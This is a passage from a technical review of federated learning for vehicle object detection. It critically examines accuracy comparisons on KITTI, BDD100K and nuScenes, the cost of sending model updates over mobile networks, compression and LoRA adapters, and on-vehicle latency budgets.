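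Most of the apparent advantage of federated training on KITTI could come from longer training. In a KITTI test of clients dropping out, one series of scores rose from 78.5 after the first round to 81.0 after the third and 87.3 after the tenth. By the third round, the clients had completed nine local epochs and the score was close to the 81.6 that centralized YOLOv8 reached after ten. Cherukuri and colleagues don't name the detector in this test, but the final score is almost the same as federated YOLOv8's 87.5.

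Their transformer test has the same problem. Deformable DETR, a faster-training successor to DETR, was trained for 50 epochs in the centralized setup and 90 local epochs in the federated one (30 rounds of 3). The federated version scored 74.7 on KITTI and 58.0 on BDD100K, compared with 68.1 and 53.6 for the centralized version.

A third test divided KITTI among 60 clients in two ways. With separate shares, the federation scored 69.7. When each client received five consecutive shares, overlapping with its neighbours', the score rose to 88.1. Cherukuri and colleagues take this as evidence that clients need enough data. That may be right, but having five times as many images also gave each client five times as many training steps per local epoch, which could also explain the gain.

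The split was also easier than it looks. The clients differed mainly in how much data they had, although Cherukuri and colleagues describe the split as an uneven distribution of object classes. In their label counts, cars make up between 55% and 57% of the objects on every BDD100K client, while the largest client has 66 times as many objects as the smallest. The split therefore tests the effect of unequal amounts of data but gives little evidence about cars that see different kinds of roads.

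Cherukuri and colleagues did not have the time or resources for repeated trials, so FedProx's advantage of 0 to 0.5 points over FedAvg is too small to interpret. One FedAvg setting, YOLOv5 on BDD100K at 640 pixels, scores 59.3 in one table and 58.9 in another.

Image size had a much larger effect. With FedAvg, YOLOv8 scored 41.2 on BDD100K at 320 pixels, 61.5 at 640 and 66.7 at 960. On KITTI it scored 71.2, 87.5 and 90.2 at the same sizes. The size used by the largest client mattered most. With the other clients training on KITTI at 640 pixels, the score was 88.5 when the largest client trained at 960 and 81.2 when it trained at 320. The same change on the smallest client moved the score by about one point.

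The asynchronous method, FedAsync, did much worse than FedAvg on the two more varied datasets. It lost 16 to 17 points on BDD100K and 18 to 19 on nuScenes, compared with 4 to 6 on KITTI. Cherukuri and colleagues attribute this to fast clients, whose updates dominate the shared model. Unequal training may also contribute here. The test was limited to ten updates, and if each came from a single client, the server combined 10 client updates on BDD100K instead of the 80 that FedAvg used. The results are a reason for caution about asynchronous training with few updates, but they don't show how accurate it would be after more.

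### A win that came from extra data

A fair comparison of centralized and federated training requires equal amounts of data as well as equal numbers of epochs. *Vehicular Federated Learning for Pedestrian Detection under Adverse Image Conditions*, by Fittipaldi, Avena and colleagues, compares a Faster R-CNN trained centrally for 100 epochs with one trained on five clients for 10 rounds of 10 local epochs. Both versions started from pretrained weights and were tested on the same images. With equal data, the AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 99.82 for centralized training and 99.79 for federated training.

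They then simulated harder conditions with less data:

| Condition | Centralized | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer images | 92.52 | 97.71 |
| Heavy rain | 96.13 | 97.67 |
| Motion blur | 51.82 | 88.24 |
| Inexact boxes | 91.47 | 92.24 |

In the test with fewer images, the centralized model and each of the five clients had 24 images before augmentation (adding altered copies), so the federation learned from five times as much data. The other three tests used similarly reduced datasets. Fittipaldi and colleagues acknowledge that the extra client data explain the federated model's advantage. They argue that cars may hold images that the company can't collect. This is a good reason to use those images, but the 36-point difference under motion blur doesn't show that federated training is better than centralized training on the same images.

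The experiment was also very small, with a dataset of 170 photographs of pedestrians. None were taken from a car, and software added the rain and blur. Scores in the equal-data test were near 100, which left almost no room for a difference to appear.

### Day, night and weather

Cherukuri and colleagues also trained separate federations on day and night images from BDD100K and tested each on both. The scores are again mAP@0.5 in percent:

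| Detector | Day training, day test | Day training, night test | Night training, night test | Night training, day test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 57.2 | 48.8 | 50.5 | 46.4 |
| YOLOv8 | 62.5 | 51.3 | 54.2 | 48.6 |
| YOLOv11 | 61.7 | 49.8 | 53.1 | 47.1 |
| Deformable DETR | 63.85 | 42.35 | 49.77 | 41.94 |

These values come from the paper's table, but its text gives different ones in several places, such as 52.9 for YOLOv8 trained and tested at night.

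Every detector scored highest in the lighting it was trained in. The day-trained YOLOv8 scored 11.2 points lower on night images than on daytime images. A YOLOv8 trained at night scored only 2.9 points higher on the same night images, so most of the drop seems to come from night scenes being harder. The training data mattered more on daytime images, where the night-trained YOLOv8 scored 13.9 points below the day-trained one. Of the four detectors trained on daytime images, Deformable DETR scored highest by day and lowest at night. The experiment doesn't include a federation with both day and night clients, which a real fleet would have.

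For weather, Cherukuri and colleagues compared YOLOv8 trained only on the weather in the test with YOLOv8 trained on all five kinds. The second and third columns describe the BDD100K images available for each kind of weather:

| Weather | Images | Share taken at night | Trained on this weather | Trained on all weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 42,690 | 61% | 64.9 | 61.8 |
| Overcast | 10,009 | 1% | 65.5 | 62.1 |
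| Cloudy | 5,619 | 1% | 63.9 | 63.7 |
| Rainy | 5,808 | 43% | 59.0 | 59.1 |
| Snowy | 6,316 | 40% | 63.6 | 57.9 |

The specialized model scored 5.7 points higher in snow but no higher in rain. Cherukuri and colleagues conclude that mixing all the conditions isn't enough. Their evidence is weak, because it comes from single runs and the test images were the one-fifth of the dataset that was assigned to client 3. They don't say whether client 3 also trained on those images. If it did, that would raise the scores.

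The clear-weather result is also hard to reconcile with the lighting test. Most of the clear images show night scenes, yet YOLOv8 scored 64.9 on them, more than on either day or night images alone. This may be because the weather test used only daytime images.

Verhoog and colleagues found the opposite for 3D detection on nuScenes. In each of the five conditions, their centralized model, trained on all conditions, outperformed a model trained only on that condition. The advantage was small on clear days in Boston, with a nuScenes detection score (NDS) of 0.66 against 0.64, and large on clear nights in Singapore, with 0.64 against 0.24. The night client had only 71 training scenes. Whether mixed training helps probably depends on how much data each condition has.

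### Why the two studies' scores aren't comparable

YOLOv8 scored 87.5 on KITTI in Cherukuri and colleagues' federation, and YOLOv7 scored 68.3 in Quéméneur and Cherkaoui's. The first score is mAP@0.5 and the second is the stricter average over ten thresholds, so the difference doesn't show that the first federation worked better. In the earlier example with four cars, the stricter metric lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.53.

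The studies also used different detectors, test images and amounts of training. For their second dataset, Quéméneur and Cherkaoui used nuImages, while Cherukuri and colleagues used nuScenes, which has different images and labels. Because of these differences, no formula can convert one study's scores into the other's.

It makes more sense to compare the gap between federated and centralized accuracy within each study, but that gap also depends on the measure. If federated training mainly makes the bounding boxes less exact, the loss will be small at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and larger in the average over ten thresholds. A paper that reports only mAP@0.5 can therefore make federated training look closer to centralized training than it is.

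### Detection in three dimensions

For 3D detection, nuScenes counts a predicted box as correct when its centre is close enough to the object's centre, and averages the results over four distance limits. The resulting mAP values are therefore not comparable with those for 2D image boxes.

Two studies on nuScenes show how much the division of data among vehicles can affect accuracy. *Personalized FedM2former* (2025) divided the data randomly and equally among 30 simulated vehicles. Over ten runs, its federated detector reached a mean mAP of 70.23%, compared with 70.31% for centralized training. The centralized model learned faster. A random split gives the vehicles similar data, although the paper presents it as a way to make their data varied. The paper also compares 100 rounds of one method with 100 iterations of the other, which may not represent equal amounts of training.

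Verhoog and colleagues instead split the data by city, weather and time of day. Besides the federated results in the previous section, they give scores for centralized training. The averages over the test scenes are:

| Training | mAP | NDS | AP for cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| FedCKA | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Own data only | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| FedAvg | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

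With this split, FedAvg lost 35 points of mAP and FedCKA lost 7. The split is the most obvious change from *Personalized FedM2former*, which found a near-tie, but the two studies also used different detectors, so the split can't explain the whole difference in results.

FedCKA's remaining gap looks smaller in NDS. Over three runs, the centralized model averaged 0.658 (SD 0.014) and FedCKA averaged 0.635 (SD 0.008). Verhoog and colleagues trained all the federated methods equally, but they don't state how many epochs they used for the centralized model. Their comparison with centralized training is therefore less certain than their comparison among federated methods.

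The table also compares one centralized model with five FedCKA models, each tested on its own client's conditions. With all conditions weighted equally, the centralized model had an average NDS of 0.65. The FedCKA models averaged 0.60 on their own clients' conditions but 0.51 on those of other clients. For a car that stays in one city but also drives at night or in rain, the loss in NDS compared with the centralized model could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.14.

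*Federated Foundation Models over Vehicular Networks* tested 2D and 3D detection on Waymo's driving data from several American cities, first with 20 simulated vehicles and then with 40. Each vehicle trained on three 20-second clips, updating small added modules while most of the large pretrained model stayed fixed. Centralized training scored higher than every federated method, and vehicles that trained alone did worst. The paper treats the centralized result as a hypothetical upper limit, so it is more useful for comparing federated methods than for measuring how much federation reduces accuracy.

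Other 2026 studies compare the methods under more equal conditions, but not for driving. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) tested small YOLO models under one protocol on four simulated drones with different kinds of data. Federated training consistently outperformed training on a single drone and came close to centralized training. *Fed3D* (2026) used the same network and training details for all methods in 3D detection of indoor scenes, and its own method beat standard federated ones by 0.2 to 4.8 points. That spread is much smaller than the one Verhoog and colleagues found, which again suggests that results may not carry over from one dataset to another.

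### What an average can hide

mAP gives every class equal weight, so a serious loss in one class can disappear among small gains in the others. KITTI has eight classes. Suppose federated training lowers the AP for pedestrians from 60 to 44 and raises the AP for each of the other seven classes by 2 points. The mAP changes by (−16 + 7 × 2) / 8 = −0.25 points, which most papers would call a tie. With 23 classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the mAP by a single point.

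Rare classes cause a different problem, because their scores rest on few examples. In Cherukuri and colleagues' work with KITTI, the clients had 170 labelled sitting people in total, and one client had only seven. If a test set contains ten such people, finding or missing one of them changes recall by 10 percentage points, and two runs can differ that much by chance.

Researchers sometimes leave out the rarest classes. Cherukuri and colleagues excluded trains from BDD100K, and police vehicles, ambulances and people in wheelchairs from nuScenes, because there were too few examples to learn from. This makes the average more stable, but the average then doesn't cover some of the road users a car most needs to recognise.

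Such losses occurred in the 3D comparison. On rainy nights in Singapore, FedCKA reached an AP of 0.82 for cars, almost the same as the centralized model's 0.84, but its mAP was 0.41, compared with 0.58. The test scenes for this condition contain only four of the ten classes, so the three classes other than cars must have averaged about 0.27 with FedCKA and 0.49 with centralized training. These figures are rough because there were only three test scenes, but the car scores alone would not have shown the loss. A comparison meant to support decisions about real vehicles should therefore give the AP for pedestrians and cyclists separately, by day and at night, along with the number of labelled objects behind each figure.

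## Sending updates over mobile networks and scaling to a fleet

Most of the accuracy tests above ran inside a computer cluster or on a single machine, where updates are easy to send. A real car has to send them over a mobile network or wait until it is parked near Wi-Fi. Federated training can also transfer more data than uploading the images would, depending on the size of the detector, the number of rounds and how many images the car holds.

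### How much data a car exchanges

In every round, a participating car downloads the shared model and uploads an update of about the same size. If one transfer has size $S$ and the car takes part in $R$ rounds, its total traffic is

$$D = 2RS$$

Quéméneur and Cherkaoui measured the size of one transfer for four versions of YOLOv7. The accuracy column gives each version's mAP, in percent, on nuImages with ten classes after federated training.

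| Detector | One transfer | 30 rounds, both directions | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7-tiny | 12.2 MB | 0.7 GB | 33.3 |
| YOLOv7 | 74.8 MB | 4.5 GB | 47.6 |
| YOLOv7-X | 142.1 MB | 8.5 GB | 49.4 |
| YOLOv7-W6 | 162.6 MB | 9.8 GB | 53.1 |

Choosing the smallest detector cuts the traffic to a sixth of the standard version's but lowers accuracy by 14 points. Running fewer, longer rounds also reduces traffic, with little or no loss of accuracy in the tests above. The standard YOLOv7 exchanges 1.5 GB over 10 rounds of 15 local epochs, compared with 4.5 GB over 30 rounds of 5.

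For the KITTI clients, uploading the images would have used less data than federated training of the standard YOLOv7. Each client held about 1,120 images. A typical image is 1,242 by 375 pixels and takes up 1.4 MB uncompressed, so the whole set comes to 1.6 GB. Federated training needs 2.2 GB for the uploads alone. YOLOv7-tiny needs 0.7 GB for uploads and downloads combined, which is less than the uncompressed images but more than compressed ones would need. With the 88.6% saving achieved in the *HydraSpace* tests, the images would shrink to about 0.18 GB.

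The nuImages clients had more and larger images, on average 6,700 each at 1,600 by 900 pixels. An average client's images take up 29 GB uncompressed, more than six times the 4.5 GB of traffic for federated YOLOv7. With the same compression as before, they take up 3.3 GB, which is again less than the federated traffic. In general, federation saves traffic when a car would otherwise upload more than $2RS/s$ images of size $s$. For YOLOv7 over 30 rounds, that is about 3,200 uncompressed KITTI images or 28,000 compressed ones.

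Papers often make the reduction in data sent look larger by comparing a single model transfer with raw sensor data. In *Sense4FL*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025) compare a 52 MB medium-sized YOLOv8 with a camera that produces 1,493 megabits of raw video per second. The model is as large as 0.28 seconds of that video, but nobody would upload uncompressed video, and training takes many transfers. In *Federated Deep Learning Meets Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) compare a 60 MB detector with one minute of lidar data, which takes up 1,000 MB. They acknowledge that training takes several rounds but expect a well-pretrained model to need only a few. Counting both uploads and downloads, the model traffic exceeds 1,000 MB in the ninth round.

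A company can also reuse uploaded images to train its next detector, while a federation has to repeat the whole exchange of model updates. Quéméneur and Cherkaoui tried 15 combinations of server settings, which would have required each client to transfer about 67 GB over a real network.

In a large fleet, the server can select only $m$ of $N$ cars in each round, which reduces the average traffic per car to $2RS \cdot m/N$. If training takes 500 rounds, with 100 of 10,000 cars in each, a car takes part five times on average and exchanges 0.75 GB for the standard YOLOv7. The server still has to handle 7.5 TB in total.

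### Sending an update from a moving car

A car at 50 km/h crosses a 500-metre stretch of coverage in 36 seconds. Downloading YOLOv7 and uploading the update moves 149.6 MB, or about 1,200 megabits, so the connection must average 33 Mbit/s even if training takes no time. If training takes 20 seconds, 16 are left for the transfers, and the required speed rises to 75 Mbit/s. YOLOv7-tiny would need 5.4 Mbit/s if training took no time. Cars in the same cell share its capacity, so ten of them exchanging YOLOv7 at once need about 330 Mbit/s in total, again ignoring training time.

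Vehicle studies assume very different network speeds. *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* cites 4 Mbit/s, at which the YOLOv7 exchange would take five minutes and the car would travel 4 km. Ma and colleagues assume full coverage and upload speeds of at least 40 Mbit/s, which would cut the exchange to 30 seconds. Neither study measured network speeds on the road, so a company would have to measure them along its cars' own routes, especially for uploads, which are usually slower than downloads.

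The 36-second limit matters if a single roadside unit combines the updates, or if there are gaps in coverage between units. An ordinary mobile network avoids this limit by passing a moving car's connection from one base station to the next, so a transfer can continue across cells. Ma and colleagues rely on this by letting any base station forward the update to a central server.

Waiting for home Wi-Fi avoids most of the problem of sending updates over mobile networks. A YOLOv7 update takes 30 seconds to upload at 20 Mbit/s, which is fast enough for a parked car. But if a car completes one round per night, 30 rounds take a month. Cars that park on the street may never connect, and their owners probably drive more in dense city centres than owners with garages. A federation that relies only on home Wi-Fi could therefore train on too few images of city centres.

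A slow but steady connection can be enough to train a small model. In *Federated Learning for Object Detection*, the 2026 drone study, the company Sherpa.ai limited each of four clients to 600 kbit/s in both directions. It trained YOLO11 nano, a very small detector, for 10 rounds, with each client transferring about 16 MB each way per round. Training took 3 hours 20 minutes, compared with 2 hours without the limit. At 600 kbit/s, a 16 MB transfer takes 3.6 minutes, so the 20 transfers per client would take 71 minutes, close to the 80-minute increase. For the standard YOLOv7 over 30 rounds at the same speed, the transfers alone would take almost 17 hours.

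Sherpa.ai describes the accuracy under the speed limit as comparable to the full-speed result but gives no figure. Accuracy was unlikely to change much, because a slower connection delays the updates without altering them. Centralized training took longer, at 4 hours 30 minutes, but the federation had four machines working in parallel. The clients were cloud servers with a constant speed limit, so the test didn't include weak signals or broken connections, though even NVIDIA's data centres had outages of several minutes.

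### Lower precision and sparse updates

Training programs usually store each weight in 32 bits. Quéméneur and Cherkaoui sent them in 16 bits, which halves the traffic. The sizes above already include this saving. They didn't test whether the lower precision affected accuracy.

Sending the change in each weight, instead of the weight itself, reduces the error from rounding to 16 bits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0005 apart. If training raises a weight from 0.6 to 0.6001, both values round to the same number and the change is lost. But a 16-bit number can represent the change of 0.0001 almost exactly. FedPylot's clients return changes, but its server still sends complete weights.

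Using 8 bits per change instead of 16 halves the size of the update again. The car divides the range between its lowest and highest changes into about 250 steps. If the changes range from -0.01 to 0.01, each step is about 0.00008, and any change smaller than half a step becomes zero. One unusually large change makes all the steps coarser, so programs often use a separate range for each layer. Rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that give the right value on average, keeps small changes from being lost when the server averages updates from many cars.

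A sparse update contains only the largest changes to the model's weights. YOLOv7 has about 37 million weights, so an update that covers 1% of them contains about 370,000 values. Each value takes 2 bytes, plus perhaps 4 bytes for its position in the model, so the update shrinks from 74.8 MB to 2.2 MB. Positions take up two thirds of the 2.2 MB.

The car can save the changes it didn't send and add them to its next update. Suppose a weight should rise by 0.001 in every round, but the car sends only changes of at least 0.004. By saving the smaller changes, the car can send their total in the fourth round instead of never sending them. The method works well for data centres, but a customer's car that takes part in five of 500 rounds has few chances to send what it saved, and by then the saved changes may be outdated. This is a particular concern for rare objects, because their effect on the weights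 may be small in any one round.

Sparse uploads also do little to reduce the size of downloads. If 100 cars each picked 1% of the weights at random, their combined update would change 63% of the model. A car that has missed several rounds needs the complete current model anyway.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the number of weights that a car trains in the first place. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ with $h$ rows and $w$ columns and learns a correction to it as the product of two narrow matrices:

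$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ is an $h \times r$ matrix and $A$ is $r \times w$, where $r is the rank, so the car uploads $r(h+w)$ numbers instead of $hw$. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and a rank of 16, that is 32,768 numbers instead of 1,048,576, or 1/32 as many. A low rank limits how the matrix can change, so the detector may not be able to learn everything it otherwise could from the new images.

The server should multiply each car's matrices $B$ and $A$ before averaging, because averaging them separately gives a different result. Suppose one car returns $B = A = 1$ and another returns $B = A = 3$, with single numbers in place of matrices. Their corrections $BA$ are 1 and 9, with a mean of 5, but averaging $B$ and $A$ separately gives 2 × 2 = 4.

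Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fed-DLoRA*, choose the rank and the participating cars together. Their upper bound on the average squared gradient, a measure of how far training is from settling, contains two terms that depend on these choices:

$$\frac{\eta\beta\sigma^2}{|\mathcal{S}|} + M^2(K - Lr)$$

Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of cars in the round, $L$ the number of layers, and $K$ the total rank the layers could have without the restriction. The remaining symbols are constants for the learning rate, the smoothness of the loss, and the noise and size of the gradients. More cars reduce the first term, and a higher rank reduces the second. But a higher rank also makes each update larger, so fewer cars can send theirs.

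For every rank from 1 to 32, the server calculates the least bandwidth each car needs to finish training and uploading before it leaves the cell. It admits the cars that need the least bandwidth first, until it uses up the available 10 MHz. Then it picks the rank with the lowest bound. The rule favours cars with a good signal and plenty of time in the cell, and ignores what data they have collected on the road.

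The simulation comparing Fed-DLoRA with FedAvg had one base station with a range of 500 metres and cars moving at 12 to 22 metres per second. Fed-DLoRA needed 77% less upload traffic and 39% less time to reach 50% accuracy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adapters, because Fed-DLoRA selected its cars carefully while FedAvg, in the timing test, used a random fifth of them. The traffic figure also excludes downloads, and the server still sends the full model to every selected car.

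The task was also much simpler than object detection. A network with 2.75 million weights sorted small pictures into ten classes, using the standard test set CIFAR-10. The network started from random weights, whereas a car would normally adapt a pretrained detector. The results are a reason to try adapters for detection, but they don't show how much accuracy a detector would lose.

### Training with a single upload

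One-shot federated learning replaces the repeated rounds with a single upload from each car. With the standard YOLOv7, each car would upload 74.8 MB and later download the finished model, using one-thirtieth of the traffic of 30 rounds. Combining the models is difficult because averaging their weights often works badly after they have trained separately for a long time.

Lian, Gómez and López (2025), in *FedS2R*, use knowledge distillation instead. They tested it on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel rather than drawing boxes. Three clients each trained a large transformer on a different synthetic driving dataset, and the server had the images of a fourth dataset without using their labels. Training then continued as follows:

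1. Each client sends its finished model to the server once.
2. The client models label the server's images. For each of eight classes of moving objects, such as trucks and bicycles, the server computes the share of pixels that each model assigns to the class. It divides the standard deviation of these shares by their mean.
3. A result above 1 means that the models disagree strongly or rarely find the class. An image generator then produces 100 extra street scenes containing it.
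4. The server averages the clients' internal image features and passes them through each client's output layers.
5. A new model learns to reproduce all the clients' outputs on the original and generated images.

Lian and colleagues tested the result on five sets of real street images. The scores are mean IoU over all classes, in percent, averaged over the five sets. They repeated the experiment with each of the four datasets on the server:

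| Dataset on the server | Model trained on that dataset alone | One-shot FedAvg | FedS2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthia | 36.4 | 37.2 | 58.5 |
| Synscapes | 46.9 | 48.5 | 58.4 |
| UrbanSyn | 51.9 | 53.9 | 58.4 |
| GTA5 | 53.7 | 55.7 | 56.0 |

A centralized model trained on all four datasets scored 60.7, so FedS2R came within 2.2 to 4.7 points of it. That is impressive for a single upload, especially since the centralized model also had the labels for the server's dataset.

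FedS2R scored 4.1 to 4.8 points higher than the best single client model in each row. This gain is a better measure of what combining the models achieved than the 21-point advantage over FedAvg in the first row. FedAvg also trained on the server's labelled images in this comparison, and its score was always within 2 points of training on those images alone. It did badly with Synthia on the server mainly because Synthia is the weakest dataset.

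Much of the result came from ordinary distillation, which scored 56.4 with Synthia on the server. Adding the averaged features and generated images raised the score to 58.5. Only one class, trains, passed the threshold for extra images.

The method suits a few data centres better than a fleet. Each client had at least 7,500 labelled images, enough to train a good model alone, while a car with a few hundred images would send a much weaker one. The new model also needs 100 output slots per client, which came to 300 in the experiment but would come to a million with 10,000 cars, so the server would first have to merge cars into groups. A one-shot federation also has no later round in which to correct a client's mistakes.

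### Combining updates at the roadside

In hierarchical aggregation, a nearby server combines the updates from its area and sends only the result to a central server. Suppose 100 cars train the 60 MB detector mentioned by Wang and colleagues, with ten cars near each of ten roadside servers. If the cars sent their updates directly, the central server would receive 6 GB per round. If the roadside servers combine the updates first, it receives 0.6 GB. Each car still uploads 60 MB over the mobile network, so this reduces traffic only on the wired part of the network.

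The roadside servers also have to report how many images their averages represent. If these counts are correct, one roadside round followed by one central round gives exactly the FedAvg result. If the roadside servers run several rounds before reporting, the models for different areas drift apart, just as individual clients' models do.

Wang and colleagues propose training the detector in three stages. The company first pretrains it in the cloud on labelled data. When a car notices a detection error, it signals the roadside server to start a local federation with nearby vehicles and fixed sensors. The cloud then combines the models from different areas. Each stage has its own traffic budget. In the local stage, for example, the number of rounds multiplied by the number of vehicles and the model size must fit within the available wireless capacity. Wang and colleagues also fit curves that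 predict how accuracy improves with more training images or rounds, so that the network can give more capacity to the models that benefit most.

To send even less data, vehicles and roadside sensors in their design can share bounding boxes and a measure of uncertainty instead of weights. The roadside server averages the boxes, counting uncertain ones less, and each car trains its detector to match the result. This can also supply missing labels, since a sensor on a tall pole may see a pedestrian whom a parked van hides from the car. But the boxes need accurate positions and times. At 50 km/h, a delay of a tenth of a second misplaces a car by 1.4 metres. The training isn't urgent, so the server can reduce such errors by aligning a longer sequence of frames.

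### Choosing cars by their routes

A server that simply selects the cars with the best connections may get many copies of the same view. In Sense4FL, Ma and colleagues also consider where the cars are going, because a car's training images depend on its route. One round works like this:

1. Cars that are willing to take part report their position and direction.
2. The server estimates each car's possible routes and how likely it is to finish its upload in time.
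3. It selects a fixed number of cars and tells each one how many street blocks to record. A longer recording may be more representative, but it leaves less time for training and uploading.
4. The cars record images, train and return their updates.

The server needs to know roughly which objects appear in each block. It can estimate this from satellite images and traffic data, or ask some cars for object counts. Ma and colleagues show that an upper bound on the training loss depends on how closely the selected data match the whole region. In simplified form, the server minimises

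$$\delta \sum_v a_v \sum_i |p_v^i - p^i| \; + \; \sum_i \Bigl|\sum_v a_v\, p_v^i - p^i\Bigr|$$

where $p_v^i$ is the share of class $i$ in car $v$'s data, $p^i$ is its share in the region, and $a_v$ is the car's weight in the average. The first part measures how unusual each car's data are, and the second how unusual their combined data are. The factor $\delta$ is zero if cars take a single local step and grows as they take more.

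Suppose 70% of the objects in a region are cars and 30% are pedestrians. The server could select one vehicle from a highway that sees only cars and one from a school street that sees 40% cars and 60% pedestrians. Their combined mix matches the region's, so the second part is 0, but each vehicle's own mix differs from the region's by 0.6, so the first part is 0.6. The server could instead select two vehicles that both see 80% cars and 20% pedestrians, which makes each part 0.2. The first pair has the lower total when $\delta = 0$ (0 against 0.2), but the second pair does when $\delta = 1$ (0.4 against 0.6). Under this bound, $\delta$ already exceeds 1 when each car takes two steps, so client drift quickly becomes more important than variety.

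Finding the best selection is computationally hard. The algorithm first picks the cars with the lowest value for the first part, then swaps cars as long as this lowers the total. The final total is at most $(1+\delta)/\delta$ times the lowest possible total, which is at most about twice as high when $\delta$ is close to 1.

Ma and colleagues divided nuImages pictures from one district of Singapore into 36 blocks and simulated traffic there. In each 30-second round, the server selected 10 of about 100 cars to train YOLOv7. Over 15 repetitions, Sense4FL reached a higher mAP than selecting cars at random, by their chance of uploading in time, or to cover the most blocks. It also did better when the researchers moved the trained model to Boston and continued training there. The paper shows the size of the gains only in graphs.

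The assumed timings are too optimistic. Uploading the model takes about 15 seconds at 40 Mbit/s, but the deadline doesn't include the time to download it first. The simulated cars could perform 10 billion calculations per second. YOLO11 nano, which is much smaller than YOLOv7, needs 6.6 billion for a single 640-pixel image, according to the drone study. Each car trains on two batches of 32 images, and just running YOLO11 nano on them, without any training, would take 42 seconds. A modern car computer is much faster, but the simulation doesn't show that YOLOv7 could train within a 30-second round. The selection method also reduces privacy, since the server has to know where cars are and predict where they will go.

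### When clients are missing

Cherukuri and colleagues tested what happens when BDD100K clients are missing from training. They had split the data very unevenly among eight clients, so the pairs they removed differ greatly in size. The scores are mAP@0.5 in percent, and the shares come from their counts of labelled objects:

| Missing clients | Share of all labelled objects | Score |
|---|---|---|
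| 1 and 2 | 75% | 47.8 |
| 3 and 4 | 19% | 52.8 |
| 5 and 6 | 5% | 56.8 |
| 7 and 8 | 2% | 59.1 |

The drop to 47.8 followed the loss of two clients that held three quarters of the data. In a fleet of 1,000 cars with similar amounts of data each, two cars would hold only 0.2%.

Even the amount of data doesn't explain all the results. When only client 1 was missing, the federation lost half of the labelled objects but scored 58.6. Without clients 3 and 4, it lost much less data but scored almost 6 points lower. The mix of objects isn't an obvious explanation either, because it was similar across clients. Cherukuri and colleagues ran each test once and don't name the detector, so chance or a difference in the set-up may be responsible.

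The tests also don't cover the most likely problem in a fleet, which is that some kinds of cars drop out more often than others. The remaining cars still represent the fleet well if 5% drop out at random, but if the missing 5% are most of the cars that drive on mountain roads, the average score may barely change while the detector gets worse on those roads. The server should therefore record which regions and conditions the completed updates come from, as far as privacy allows.

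### Sixty clients, 800 clients and a real fleet

In Cherukuri and colleagues' test with 60 KITTI clients, giving each client five times as many images raised the score by 18 points. The clients' shares overlapped, so the federation had no additional images in total. Real cars rarely hold copies of each other's images, so a company can't get this improvement just by adding more cars. It would have to let each car collect more images before training.

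The researchers also ran 800 clients and report that this was feasible, but give no accuracy figures. The clients were programs that took turns on one data-centre graphics card, and the study didn't model bandwidth or delays. The test shows that Flower, the federated-learning software they used, can keep track of 800 clients and combine their updates. Flower's developers say they had already simulated a pool of 15 million clients, with up to 1,000 training at once.

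In the simulation, the updates never left the machine, but a fleet of 800 cars would have to send them over a mobile network. The YOLOv8 version in their other tests has 68 million weights, or 136 MB at 16 bits each. If each car downloaded and uploaded the full model, the server would transfer 218 GB per round, much of it at the same time.

Waiting for every car to finish a round would also stop working as the fleet grows. If each car has a 95% chance of finishing, the chance that all of them finish is 81% in a small test with four cars, about 5% with 60 cars and practically zero with 800. The server would have to invite more cars than it needs, set a deadline and average the updates that arrive by then, so updates from slow or badly connected cars would be less likely to be included. A realistic test would therefore need cars that train at the same time on different computers, with connection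 speeds and interruptions recorded from actual driving.

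## Meeting real-time limits on the vehicle's computer

A slow connection only delays training, but the car's computer has to process each camera frame within a fraction of a second. If the car is a client, the same computer may also have to train the detector, which takes much more memory and time than running it.

### Frames, rounds and releases

A camera that takes 15 frames per second delivers a frame every 67 milliseconds, and the detector should finish each one before the next arrives. A training round takes minutes to days, depending on the cars' computers, the number of images and how long the server waits. Releasing a new detector takes weeks or more, because the company has to test and approve it first. If the detector finishes a frame late, the car may brake too late, whereas a delayed training round only means that the cars keep using their current detector for longer.

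A client therefore needs both the released detector, which processes the camera frames, and a separate copy for training. Federated training doesn't change inference latency as long as the architecture (the type, number and size of the layers) stays the same, because the computer performs the same calculations whatever the weights are. The only step that can take longer is removing overlapping boxes, if the new weights produce more boxes.

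Federated learning can change latency by leading a company to use a different architecture. Su and colleagues' personalization method, for example, runs two complete detectors on every frame. A company might also choose a smaller detector because its cars can't train a larger one. The smaller detector would run faster but probably be less accurate.

### From the camera to the brakes

Detection is only part of the delay between a camera exposure and a braking request. The table shows one possible latency budget, using assumed times, for a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

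| Step | Assumed time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Camera exposure and readout | 20 ms | 0.60 m |
| Transfer and image processing | 10 ms | 0.30 m |
| Resizing the image for the detector | 5 ms | 0.15 m |
| Detector network | 30 ms | 0.90 m |
| Removing overlapping boxes | 5 ms | 0.15 m |
| Tracking and combining with other sensors | 10 ms | 0.30 m |
| Deciding to brake | 15 ms | 0.45 m |
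| Sending the request to the brakes | 5 ms | 0.15 m |
| Total | 100 ms | 3.00 m |

A detector that ran twice as fast would save 15 ms, or 45 cm of travel. The timing of the frames can matter more. If a pedestrian steps into view just after an exposure, the camera doesn't record them until the next one, up to 67 ms and 2 m later. If the tracking program also waits until an object has appeared in three successive frames, that adds another 133 ms and 4 m. The request then reaches the brakes after 300 ms and 9 m, and the detector network accounts for only a tenth of that delay.

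### Why the slowest frames matter most

If a detector takes 30 ms for each of 999 frames and 300 ms for one, the average is 30.3 ms, well within the 67 ms limit at 15 frames per second. But the car gets a slow frame about once a minute and travels 9 m before the detector returns a result. Four more frames arrive in the meantime, and the program has to drop them or fall behind.

*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic et al., 2025) describes a benchmark for car computers that measures 99.9th-percentile latency, the time that only one frame in 1,000 exceeds. At 15 frames per second, 54 frames per hour can still take longer than this. A stricter percentile would need many more test frames, and the benchmark's designers wanted a full set of tests to take about a day rather than weeks.

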